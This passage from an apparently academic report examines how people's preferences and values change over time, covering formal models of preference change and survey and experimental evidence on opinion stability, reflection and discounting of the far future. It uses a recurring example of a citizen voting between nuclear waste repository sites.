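| Neither | 0 | 0 | Neither site |
| Cost only | 1 | 0 | A |
| Harm only | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cost and harm | −1 | 0 | B |

Only cost motivated her first vote, but both reasons motivated her second. She may have known from the start that A would leak, so she need not have learned anything new about the site.

The theory needs only a ranking of bundles of reasons, not weights, so the effect of one reason can depend on which others are present. Cheapness might count in favour of a safe site but against a dangerous one, because it suggests that somebody skimped on safety. Cost and harm also come in amounts, which yes-or-no propositions capture badly. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) instead represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect a person's preferences at a given time.

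Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate a person, a single weighing relation can generate all her rankings exactly when she meets two conditions. First, she must be indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, her preference between two options must stay the same if a new reason starts to motivate her but is true of neither.

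Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to the condition about new reasons. A man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. He then starts to care whether he can have Bordeaux with dinner, and now prefers the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List answer that he must also have started to care whether the food is sophisticated. He probably did, but if a theorist can add an unobserved reason whenever the condition seems to fail, no case can show that it is false.

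Dietrich and List accept that the theory makes predictions only with a further hypothesis about which reasons can motivate a person, in which situations they do so, or how she weighs them. With enough such hypotheses, one could test the theory. Suppose the citizen has the weights in the table and the wording of a ballot determines what she attends to. She should then vote for A when the ballot mentions only the price, and for B when it also mentions the people downhill. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, add that a motivating property can itself depend on the context. For example, a site that is the cheapest on the ballot would lose that property if somebody proposed a cheaper one.

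These predictions only partly support the growth view. If a ballot paper can make a reason affect the citizen's preference, next year's ballot paper can undo that effect. The model represents a passing distraction in the same way as a conviction that took a year to form, so someone who wants to call the citizen's change growth has to show separately that the new reason continues to influence her.

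### The layer that stays fixed

The weights in the table never changed. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List (2014) call the way a person cares about properties her "fundamental preference relation", a term that suits the view that preferences are fixed. On this reading, the citizen always ranked a harmless site above a cheap and harmful one, but for a while she failed to apply the ranking.

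But a fixed weighing rules out some changes that seem possible. Suppose that harm to distant people had counted for only −½. With both reasons in view, A would then have scored ½ and B 0, so she could have preferred B only by ignoring the cost. If she had both reasons in view at both votes and still switched, the weights must have changed. No principle of rationality seems to forbid this, and it would be bold to propose a psychological law against it. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a person's weighing, and they note that much of moral philosophy consists of arguments about how much different reasons should weigh.

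The weighing relation can also be too disorderly to serve as a set of fixed basic wants. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a buyer compares three cars: one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. Whichever properties motivate her, she ranks the cars consistently. But she puts speed above size when only those two motivate her, size above greenness when only those two do, and greenness above speed when only those two do, so her weighing is circular. Dietrich and List trace this to which cars are available. If the market also offered cars with just one of the properties, or none, then ranking them all with all three properties in mind would force her to put the properties in order. A fixed-view theorist could say that she already has an order and hasn't found it yet, but nothing in her preferences so far would indicate which order it was.

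### Outcomes she had never imagined

A reason can motivate the citizen only if she can conceive of it, and she had never thought of people digging into the waste because they couldn't read the warnings. Becoming aware of a possibility is different from learning that it is likely. As Dietrich and List pointed out in their objection to the fixed view, ordinary updating can't raise the probability of something she had given no probability.

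The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps the ratios between them the same. Suppose she gave A a nine-in-ten chance of holding and a one-in-ten chance of leaking, and now thinks there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will dig. She splits the remaining four fifths nine to one between the old possibilities, so holding gets 0.72 and leaking gets 0.08. Ordinary Bayesian learning does the reverse. If she later learned that nobody would ever dig there, she would rule out that possibility and scale the others back up to 0.9 and 0.1.

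The ratios shouldn't always stay the same. Once she realizes the diggers were overlooked, she may reasonably wonder what else the engineers missed, and trust their figure for the leak less than before. A defender of the rule can answer that she has both become aware of a possibility and learned something about the engineers, and that the rule covers only the change in awareness.

Karni and Vierø also hold constant her preferences among gambles on familiar outcomes. This still doesn't determine how bad the digging would be. Take the scores from the start of the report: 100 if A holds, 40 if it leaks, and 90 for B, which we can suppose is too deep for anyone to reach. Let u be her score for A being dug up. A is now worth

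0.72 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.2u = 75.2 + 0.2u.

This is more than 90 only if u is above 74. She will vote for A if she scores the digging at 80 and for B if she scores it at 50. Either score is consistent with every preference she held before.

Perhaps she can work out u from a value she already has. If she cares only about how many people the waste poisons, she can estimate the number of diggers and calculate u from that. But she might think that people who break into a sealed vault are partly responsible for the harm they suffer, which would make the digging less bad than a leak. Or she might think it worse, because her country would have left them a trap that looked like treasure. Neither answer would have followed from a rule about leaks. So awareness is the growth view's clearest case of a new fundamental preference, though filling this gap, like filling others, doesn't change her old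 preferences.

### Changing as little as possible

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's model deals with preferences that are overturned. It describes a person's state by the comparisons she accepts, such as "B is better than A". That state can change in four ways: she accepts a new comparison (*revision*), gives one up (*contraction*), gains a new option to compare (*addition*), or loses one (*subtraction*). The citizen may have made a contraction in the spring, when she stopped preferring A without yet preferring B, and a revision in the autumn. If the government proposed a third site, that would be an addition.

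One new comparison usually leaves the rest of her ranking unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with three brands of mustard. Suppose there is a third site, C, and she ranks the sites A, C, B before coming to prefer B to A. Her new preference doesn't determine where C goes. Hansson says she should change her ranking as little as possible, and one can measure a change by counting the pairs it reverses. The ranking B, A, C reverses two pairs, and so does C, B, A. The ranking B, C, A reverses all three, so the rule excludes it.

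Hansson breaks the tie by letting the person's experience "loosen" some options, which then move before others do. If the person studied only B, B moves to the top and A and C keep their order. If she studied only A, A drops to the bottom. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff defends this sort of caution partly because people put work into their preferences and make plans around them, so they shouldn't discard them needlessly.

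That advice is sensible, but counting changed comparisons can be a poor way to follow it. Suppose the citizen had ranked the sites A, C, B purely by price, and C is also in the middle on safety. If harm to distant people now matters more to her than price, she should rank them B, C, A. One new reason has reversed every pair. Hansson's rule would exclude this ranking because it changes too many of her preferences, even though it may reflect the smallest change in her *reasons* that would make her prefer B. Adding the other two comparisons as inputs would fix the result, but then the model only records a ranking she reached by other means.

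### Shifting scores and disagreeing selves

Richard Bradley, who doubted that new beliefs could explain every change of taste, has a model that uses scores and extends one the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977. In Jeffrey's model, when a person becomes certain of something, she takes on the preferences she already had on the supposition that it was true. For example, if she prefers B on the supposition that the rock at A is cracked, she will prefer B once she learns that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's model covers only cases where she becomes certain, and her scores for complete possible worlds never change.

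Bradley's *generalised conditioning* lifts both restrictions. Divide the possibilities into cells that don't overlap, α₁, α₂ and so on. Let V be her old scores, W her new scores and Q her new probabilities. Her new score for any proposition β is then

W(β) = Σ [V(β and αᵢ) − V(αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] × Q(αᵢ given β).

The bracketed term is her old score for β together with αᵢ, plus the change in her score for αᵢ. Suppose the cells are "somebody is poisoned" and "nobody is poisoned", and her score for the first drops by 100 points while her score for the second stays the same. Her score for a leak at A then falls from 40 to −60. As in the earlier arithmetic, this lowers her score for A from 94 to 84, below B's 90, with the odds of a leak unchanged.

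A matching formula updates her probabilities, so the model can represent a year in which she both learned about the rock and came to care more about the people. It holds the differences within each cell constant. Every future with a poisoning in it drops by the same 100 points, whether the victims are villagers or grave robbers. If she has come to care more about one group than the other, the modeller must divide the cells more finely. The modeller must also supply the 100, because Bradley's formula only works out what follows from a change in what she cares about.

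It also assumes that she has scores to begin with. To represent someone undecided, Bradley treats her as a group of selves, or *avatars*, each with its own complete set of scores, and counts her as preferring one option to another only if they all do. Suppose B costs 10 units more than A, and the citizen has three avatars, who would pay up to 5, 15 and 50 units to prevent the leak. They all prefer clean water to poisoned water and a lower bill to a higher one. But the first would choose A and the other two B, so she has no preference between the sites. If further thought eliminates the first avatar, she prefers B, even though she still has no exact price for preventing the leak.

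This seems to describe her first vote well, if she had not yet decided how to trade water against money. It is incomplete as an account of how preferences grow, because it treats forming a preference as eliminating avatars. It leaves unexplained why thinking about strangers downhill removed the stingy avatar and not the generous one. And if none of the original avatars cared about strangers, elimination could not produce one who did.

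### Where the new reason comes from

Each of these models needs an input: a newly motivating reason, an outcome she hadn't imagined, a new comparison, or a drop of 100 points. Dietrich and List say the most about where such an input might come from, and offer three possible accounts without choosing between them. First, a reason might motivate a person as soon as she can conceive of it. Nobody divides possible worlds by whether they contain an even number of grains of sand, so nobody's preferences depend on that. But people can conceive of many things that don't motivate them. Second, a reason might motivate her only when she grasps what it would be like, as when a policy maker who knows that an invasion means war hears from somebody who has lived through one. Similarly, the citizen could have known the number of people downhill for months before she pictured one of them filling a bucket.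 Third, a reason might motivate her when she attends to it, and she can sometimes direct her attention by asking which reasons *ought* to count.

Only this version of the attention account gives reflection much of a role, since a person can conceive of something, or imagine it vividly, without judging that it matters. But if she directs her attention to distant people because she judges that they ought to count, we still need to explain what led her to judge that.

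It also does not explain why two people with the same preferences can read the same testimony and only one of them changes. Part of the answer may be that preferences differ in how *robust* they are, separately from how strong they are. Most people would go to little trouble for an extra ten dollars, but it would take something like a religious conversion to make them prefer having ten dollars less. A new lover may desperately want one person in May and another in June. Scores measure only strength, so two citizens could have identical scores and still respond differently to the same year of reading.

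Even fully explaining how a reason came to motivate someone wouldn't show that it was a good reason. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones, which bear on what a person should prefer. Someone can err in which reasons move them or in how they weigh those reasons, and can get one right without the other.

In 1984 the political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod used an early model to try to show that an agent can benefit from changing her preferences. Their agent tried out a policy, observed the results and, when they surprised her, revised what she wanted as well as what she believed. Over a wide range of conditions, she produced more than an agent whose preferences stayed fixed. Surprise supplies the missing input here, and it could well have played a part in the citizen's year. But Cohen and Axelrod could tell which agent did better because they had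 chosen in advance which output to measure, and the citizen has no such measure of whether she was right to start caring about the people downhill.

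## Whether values change over the years, and whether reflection changes them

A formal model can represent a new reason or a lower score for a leak, but it can't show how often people's values change. To find out, some researchers have asked the same people the same questions years apart. Others have asked people to reconsider choices they made minutes or weeks earlier.

### Asking the same person three times

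Suppose an interviewer asks the citizen how much the country should spend to protect people in the far future, on a scale from 0 to 10. She says 2, and two years later she says 8. She may have changed her mind for good, or she may have been in an unusual mood on one of those days. A third interview would help. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the order of the first two doesn't matter, so the best guess for the third is their average, 5. If she changed her mind and the change lasted, the best guess is 8. If she makes up an answer every time, her earlier answers don't help predict the next one, and the best guess is whatever people in general say.

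If the fixed view is right and her answers are noisy, she will return to her usual answer as long as her information and circumstances stay the same. If she learns something and remembers it, her answer can change permanently even though her fundamental preferences haven't. The growth and drift views also predict lasting changes. The flat view predicts little relation between her answers, though Chater's version allows for some because he thinks people build each answer on earlier ones.

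The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic study of this kind in 1964, using interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had changed gradually, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

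Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that the questions were vague, and that someone with a steady opinion can easily give different answers to a vague question. When he corrected for this measurement error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable. But the correction assumes that people have underlying opinions, and if they don't, the variation in their answers isn't measurement error.

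### What three interviews found

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied the three-interview test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three groups of people and interviewed each group three times over four years. The items cover opinions on subjects such as abortion, race and free speech, and habits such as going to church or to bars. For each item, Kiley and Vaisey predicted a person's third answer, y₃, from her first two:

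predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and is zero if people answer at random. The number φ is the share of the prediction that rests on the second answer rather than the first. It is 0.5 if people have settled views, and lasting changes push it towards 1. In the citizen's case, if α is 0 and β is 1, the formula predicts 5 when φ is 0.5 and 8 when φ is 1.

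For 75 of the 183 items, or about 40%, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change, since letting φ differ from 0.5 didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra flexibility. They found a little evidence of it for the other 108. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If nobody's view had really changed, about half of them, or 129, should have repeated the new answer at the third interview, because the second answer would predict the third no better than the first would. Instead, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

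That count is probably too low. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated it by chance, then 37 people changed, because 37 plus half of the remaining 220 is 147. That is still only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey themselves counted lasting changes in less than 1% of people on most items and no more than 5% on any.

But even a low rate of lasting change adds up over a lifetime. If a random 1% of people changed their minds for good on a question every two years, about 18% would do so at least once in forty years. Someone who answered all 183 questions would, on average, change for good on about 33 of them. So lasting change can be rare in any short period while most people still end up with some values they didn't start with.

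The method also misses some changes. Errors in people's answers pull φ towards 0.5, and any shift that moves everybody equally in the same direction is captured by α and does not affect φ. If all adults came to care slightly more about the future each year, at the same pace, this test would not detect it.

The results count against the strictest flat view. People gave fairly consistent answers on many policies, including some that get little public attention. When Kiley and Vaisey combined several questions about one subject into a scale, the scale was more consistent than the separate questions. We would expect this if people have real opinions but report them imprecisely, whereas averaging made-up answers would only produce another made-up answer. But the interviewers used the same wording each time, so we can't tell from these panels whether people's opinions would change if the questions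 were asked differently, as the students' preferences between bets did.

A "settled" view may have grown through reflection, so it is not necessarily a fixed fundamental preference. Kiley and Vaisey's settled model requires only that people finished changing their views before the first interview, and the youngest people in the survey were 18. Someone who formed her view on abortion by thinking hard about it at 16 and hasn't changed her mind since would count as settled.

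### Which changes lasted

Confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of any item. Kiley and Vaisey trace this to the change of president between the 2008 and 2010 interviews. The φ was 0.95 in the group they followed from 2008 to 2012, but only 0.57 in the group followed from 2010 to 2014, when Barack Obama was president throughout. The first group was asked about a different president after 2008, so lasting changes in their answers needn't involve new values. The same is true of people who lost confidence in banks, or in their chances of finding a good job, around the time of the Great Recession.

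Some habits changed permanently because something outside the person kept the change in place. A person who starts going to church makes friends there, and those friends give her a reason to keep going. People who switched political party were more likely to stay switched than people who changed whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, which they could do without anyone else knowing. Some of these changes may be drift. For example, a new churchgoer might come to share the congregation's values merely by spending Sundays with it.

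Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed evidence of lasting change. Leading politicians were changing their positions at the time, and the subject was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence that individuals were changing their minds about it. They attributed the rise mainly to younger people replacing older ones. A society can change its values in this way even if none of its members do. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few people held this view that the survey dropped the question.

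Someone who came to support gay marriage after opposing it may have learned that gay couples want much the same things from marriage as he does, or he may have known this already and come to give their wishes more weight. These explanations are hard to tell apart, but researchers could begin to do so by asking people at every interview what they believe about gay couples as well as what they think the law should be. If someone's opinion of the law changed while his beliefs about gay couples stayed the same, new information would be a poor explanation.

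A few changes fit none of these patterns, including those in how many children people consider ideal and whether they think children should obey adults or think for themselves. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that becoming a parent may be responsible. These changes are better candidates for a change in fundamental preferences, because people often value a child's independence for its own sake. But parents also learn what obedient and disobedient children are like to live with, which could also explain the change.

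Age made a clear difference to only 22 of the 108 items that showed any lasting change. Younger people changed more on most of the 22. For some of these, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether a doctor should let a dying patient die, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. Older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question few people have to think about at twenty.

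A later analysis used another statistical method on more than 500 questions from the same survey and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect views formed before adulthood. But four years is a short time to look for the effects of marriage, parenthood or retirement. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes this criticism and cites growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values change after such events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to the habit of asking whether people change instead of how much. That seems right, because a new parent who goes through one large change barely affects the percentages in a four-year survey of the whole population.

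### Basic values, and how much people expect to change

Most of these questions are about policies and habits. Psychologists who study more basic values usually ask how important people find things like security, achievement and helping others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about how AI systems influence what people want, reviews some of this research. Older people give more weight to close relationships and emotionally meaningful goals than younger people do. Studies that follow the same people through adulthood find that their personalities tend to move towards self-control and a longer-term outlook.

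One explanation for the first of these findings is that people reorganise their goals as they come to see their remaining time as short. Someone who thinks preferences are fixed can accept this, because a woman of eighty might also have spent her twenties with close friends if she had expected to die at thirty. Her preferences would then have stayed the same while her circumstances changed. Researchers could test this by comparing old people with young people who have a short time to live. The move towards self-control is harder to explain this way, because a shorter future is a reason to plan less far ahead.

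People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. People of a given age expected less change than people ten years older remembered. This was true of personality, basic values and tastes such as favourite food. The psychologists called this tendency to underestimate future change the *end-of-history illusion*.

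Critics object that the studies compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for ten years, so participants might have remembered more change than took place. Quoidbach and his colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared the personality results with changes that earlier researchers had measured directly, and they asked about favourite foods and best friends partly because people remember these fairly well.

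Another objection is that people can expect to change without predicting a different rating. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or at 6 in ten years. If she has to give one number for her future rating, 4 is a reasonable answer. The researchers would record that she expected no change, although she was certain that she would change. This is a serious problem for the studies of personality and values, in which people filled in a questionnaire as their future selves. It doesn't affect the study of tastes, in which people said whether they expected a favourite to change. People underestimated change in that study too.

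If the illusion is real, the citizen's feeling that she has finally settled what she thinks about remote people is weak evidence that she has. The illusion doesn't help us tell whether the change is growth or drift, since people could fail to foresee either. Someone may also have a new favourite band only because they have heard more music.

### Breaking a rule one accepts

At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, who was developing a theory of rational choice, to choose between hypothetical gambles. Savage's choices broke one of his own principles. He reconsidered his choices, changed them, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

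Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six principles of choice, presented as rules about coloured circles. One was transitivity. Another was *independence*, which requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it after we mix the same chance of a third gamble into both. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each rule. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, the study also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about one in ten accepted these.

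The students then chose between gambles on which people in earlier experiments had often broken the rules. Students who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed students each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them change their gambles, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. The rows below leave out a few people who made other changes.

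| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changes in the first row mostly as corrected mistakes. The students had accepted the rules before they saw any gambles, so when they revised their choices to follow the rules, they were acting on a preference they already had. The second row supports this interpretation, because students were much less willing to change their choices to fit a silly rule.

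The online results are more troubling because people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted independence itself. It is hard to believe that 31% of them were correcting mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants pay less attention, which is plausible, but inattentive people can also follow a rule merely because it is on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if some people deferred to the rule instead of seeing its point.

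Many people also left a conflict in place, and were somewhat more likely to do so at their last opportunity than at their first. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some were tired, in which case leaving the conflict doesn't show that they approved of it.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a better check on whether people revise their choices just because somebody asks them to. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and some students repeated the exercise two to four weeks later. One pair of questions offered the same gamble in two forms, once in stages and once with the final odds worked out. If a student chose differently in the two forms, Benjamin and colleagues showed both choices on one screen, asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and let the student change either, both or neither. They also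 asked students to reconsider pairs that were already consistent.

The 237 students who came to both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. They contradicted themselves in 22.4% of possible cases at first and in 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. This looks like error correction, because the students rarely changed a choice unless it conflicted with another, and they received no new facts about the investments, though they did get some training in probability.

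A student who was asked whether two answers should differ could still have guessed that the experimenter thought they shouldn't. Benjamin and colleagues accept that any experiment of this kind carries that risk. But the students did not become more consistent with one principle, which tells people to ignore what might have happened but didn't. That is hard to explain if they were only trying to please the experimenter, because they should then have become more consistent with that principle too.

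Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the students' average dislike of risk before and after they reconsidered their choices. They found no evidence of a systematic change, though their estimates were imprecise. On average, reconsidering seems to have made the students' choices more consistent without making them bolder or more cautious. Some students could have become bolder and others more cautious without changing the average, but the result does not support the growth view.

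### When people stand by the violation

The principle Savage broke in Paris is the *sure-thing principle*. To illustrate it with invented amounts, suppose somebody will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The safe option pays €10 on every ticket. The risky option pays €14 on tickets 1 to 20, nothing on tickets 21 to 25, and €10 on the rest. Now change both options so that tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing. The safe option then pays €10 on tickets 1 to 25, and the risky one pays €14 on tickets 1 to 20. Someone might well take the safe option the first time and the risky one the second. This violates Savage's principle, under which tickets 26 to 100 shouldn't affect her choice because they pay the same whichever option she takes. Allais thought her choices reasonable, because the risky option means giving up a certainty only in the first case.

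In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like these, showed each person an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result under modern conditions.

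Humphrey and Kruse paid 147 participants according to their choices. They showed Savage's argument to the 60 people who had broken the principle and Allais's argument to the 87 who had followed it. Afterwards, 61 people broke it. The total barely changed, even though 32 people had started to follow the principle and 33 had stopped.

Some of them would have switched without hearing any argument, as people do when a choice is close. But chance doesn't explain the direction of the changes. Before hearing the arguments, those who broke the principle were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse, for which nobody has a good argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

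Of all the experiments on gambles, this one comes closest to showing that a new consideration can change a preference. The 33 people who stopped following the principle had already been consistent, at least by Savage's standard, and they learned nothing new about the tickets. They heard a reason to care about certainty, and many of them apparently began to give it weight. In Dietrich and List's terms, certainty may have become a motivating reason. But they made their second choices in the same session, so the effect might not have lasted until the next day. Each person also heard only one side. Giving everyone both arguments in random order, and asking again some months later, would show whether they had weighed the reasons or had just acted on the last one they heard.

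Herweg and colleagues also let people reconsider. They think that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the standard rules look better than they are by presenting them next to silly ones, and by leaving out reasons to break them. One such reason is regret. Consider two gambles from their experiment, with columns for the four things that could happen:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
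| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the standard rules. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had €30. If she expects to find that very painful, she might sensibly take the second.

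The main analysis by Herweg and colleagues covers 237 people in Bonn, who saw four rules and gambles of this sort and could then revise everything, including choices that conflicted with no rule. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify this way, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

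Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, so they left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues include such people, but they classify a violation as intentional if someone rejected the rule at first, broke it, and then changed none of her answers. She may have had a considered objection to the rule, or she may just have wanted to finish the experiment.

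We can explain both cases without a change in fundamental preferences. A person who hates regret probably hated it before the experiment. These experiments show that people do not always want, on reflection, to be consistent with a standard principle, which is a problem for anyone who uses such principles to purify people's preferences.

### Reflection on moral questions

People are more likely to have moral views about eating meat than about gambles for a few euros, so meat is a better subject for testing whether reflection leads to new moral values. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment in which they randomly assigned university students to a class meeting on the ethics of eating meat or one on charitable giving. Students in the meat group became more likely to say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and campus purchase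 records showed that the group also bought less meat.

Since people were assigned to meetings at random, the class very probably caused the difference. The purchases also show that people changed what they bought, not just what they said. But the experiment doesn't show whether the meat group learned something about how farms treat animals, noticed that their lunches conflicted with an existing concern for animals, or began to give animal suffering more weight.

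The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend discussing them and questioning experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants often change their opinions, but they receive facts, arguments and new company all at once, so these changes are even harder to interpret than a change in what students eat. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought several hundred American voters together for such an event, called America in One Room. About a year later, the participants voted differently from a comparison group, which the organisers attributed to greater engagement with politics. If so, the weekend had a lasting effect, but it could have come from following the news more closely afterwards rather than from any new value.

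A change in someone's preferences can last even if they had no good reason for it. Kanwal and Tran note that after choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A student who orders the vegetable curry after the class on meat may like it better next month simply because she ordered it.

The test suggested earlier for the repository voters, which gives everyone the same facts but only one group moral reasoning, would also work for meat eating. To tell whether students had changed their values or corrected an error, the researchers would also have to ask them beforehand how much they thought animal suffering mattered and whether their eating matched their principles.

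If the class corrects errors, most of the change should come from students whose lunches had conflicted with their stated principles. A change in fundamental preferences would be the best explanation if students who heard the moral argument cut down on meat more than those who got only the facts, and if those who cut down included some who had knowingly and consistently given animals little weight. A year later, students persuaded by the argument should reconsider if they hear a sound objection to it, while students who had merely got used to the curry should keep eating it.

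## What understanding the remote future does to people's valuations

In the earlier example, Site B costs 3 units more than Site A. The citizen votes for B if the harm she expects from a leak, multiplied by w, the weight she gives to remote people, exceeds 3. If she expects a harm of 10 units and w is 0.2, the product is 2 and she votes for A. A year of study could double either the harm she expects or w, and either change would raise the product to 4 and lead her to vote for B.

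A *more precise forecast* changes only the harm she expects, so her fundamental preferences stay the same, like those of Gabaix and Laibson's driver.

*More vivid imagination* can raise w without changing any estimate, for example when she pictures someone downhill filling a bucket. If she already thought, on reflection, that such people matter as much as her neighbours, the image only helps her act on a preference she already had. If she didn't, and she still gives them more weight once the image has faded, a fundamental preference has changed, though she doesn't yet have a reason for the change.

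She may also feel a *stronger connection* with them. If she already cared about her descendants and learns that they will probably be among the farmers, her new concern for the farmers is a derived preference. But she might instead grow attached to the valley's people just by reading about the place for a year. That would be a new fundamental preference, and it would be drift unless she had a reason that explained it.

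Or she may find a *new reason to care*, as when she extended her clean-up rule from neighbours to strangers. Unless she already held a principle general enough to cover strangers, this changes a fundamental preference, and she can say why. The growth view most needs evidence of this kind of change.

As before, researchers could test for better forecasts by asking what odds she would accept on a leak, and for new reasons by giving her a good reply to her reason. If a vivid picture changed her valuation, the change should fade as the picture does. If a sense of connection changed it, the change should favour people who seem like her.

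### Spending effort on picturing the future

In 1889 the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk suggested that people undervalue the future partly because they picture their future wants incompletely. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, follow this idea through later economists such as Arthur Pigou, who complained that "our telescopic faculty is defective". They also distinguish two concepts that economists often confuse. *Time discounting* covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome, including doubt about whether it will happen. *Time preference* is wanting a pleasure sooner rather than later for its own sake. Weak imagination is hard to classify in these terms, because someone who can't picture next year's holiday neither doubts that it will happen nor has decided that sooner is better.

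Becker and Mulligan (1997) proposed a model in which consumers spend resources to make future pleasures easier to picture, and so discount them less.

In a small example with invented numbers, a person expects a pleasure worth F units a year from now. If she makes no effort to picture it, she gives it a weight of 0.5. If she makes e units of effort, the weight becomes 1 − 0.5/(1 + e), but each unit of effort reduces her pleasure today by one unit. She chooses e to maximize the weighted pleasure minus the effort.

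| Pleasure in a year (F) | Best effort (e) | Resulting weight | Weighted pleasure minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.875 | 25 |

The more she has to look forward to, the more patient she becomes. Suppose she has made the effort for a pleasure of 8 units, and someone offers her either 5 units now or another 8 in a year. She now values the later offer at 6 units and waits, whereas before making the effort she would have valued it at 4 and taken the 5. Becker and Mulligan use this kind of reasoning to explain how wealth and the risk of death affect patience. A rich person has more future pleasures worth picturing, and a person likely to die young has fewer. If they are right, the fact that rich people tend to be more patient doesn't show that patience made them rich.

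The model fits well with the view that basic preferences stay fixed. How much weight a person gives the future depends on how much effort she puts into picturing it, and that rule never changes, so patience is one more thing that people produce, like the music lover's appreciation. But it is odd to count the greater weight as a gain, because next year's pleasure will be just as large however well she pictures it today. Picturing it makes her better off only if she enjoys looking forward to it, or if she already wanted to give the future more weight than she did, which would be a second-order preference.

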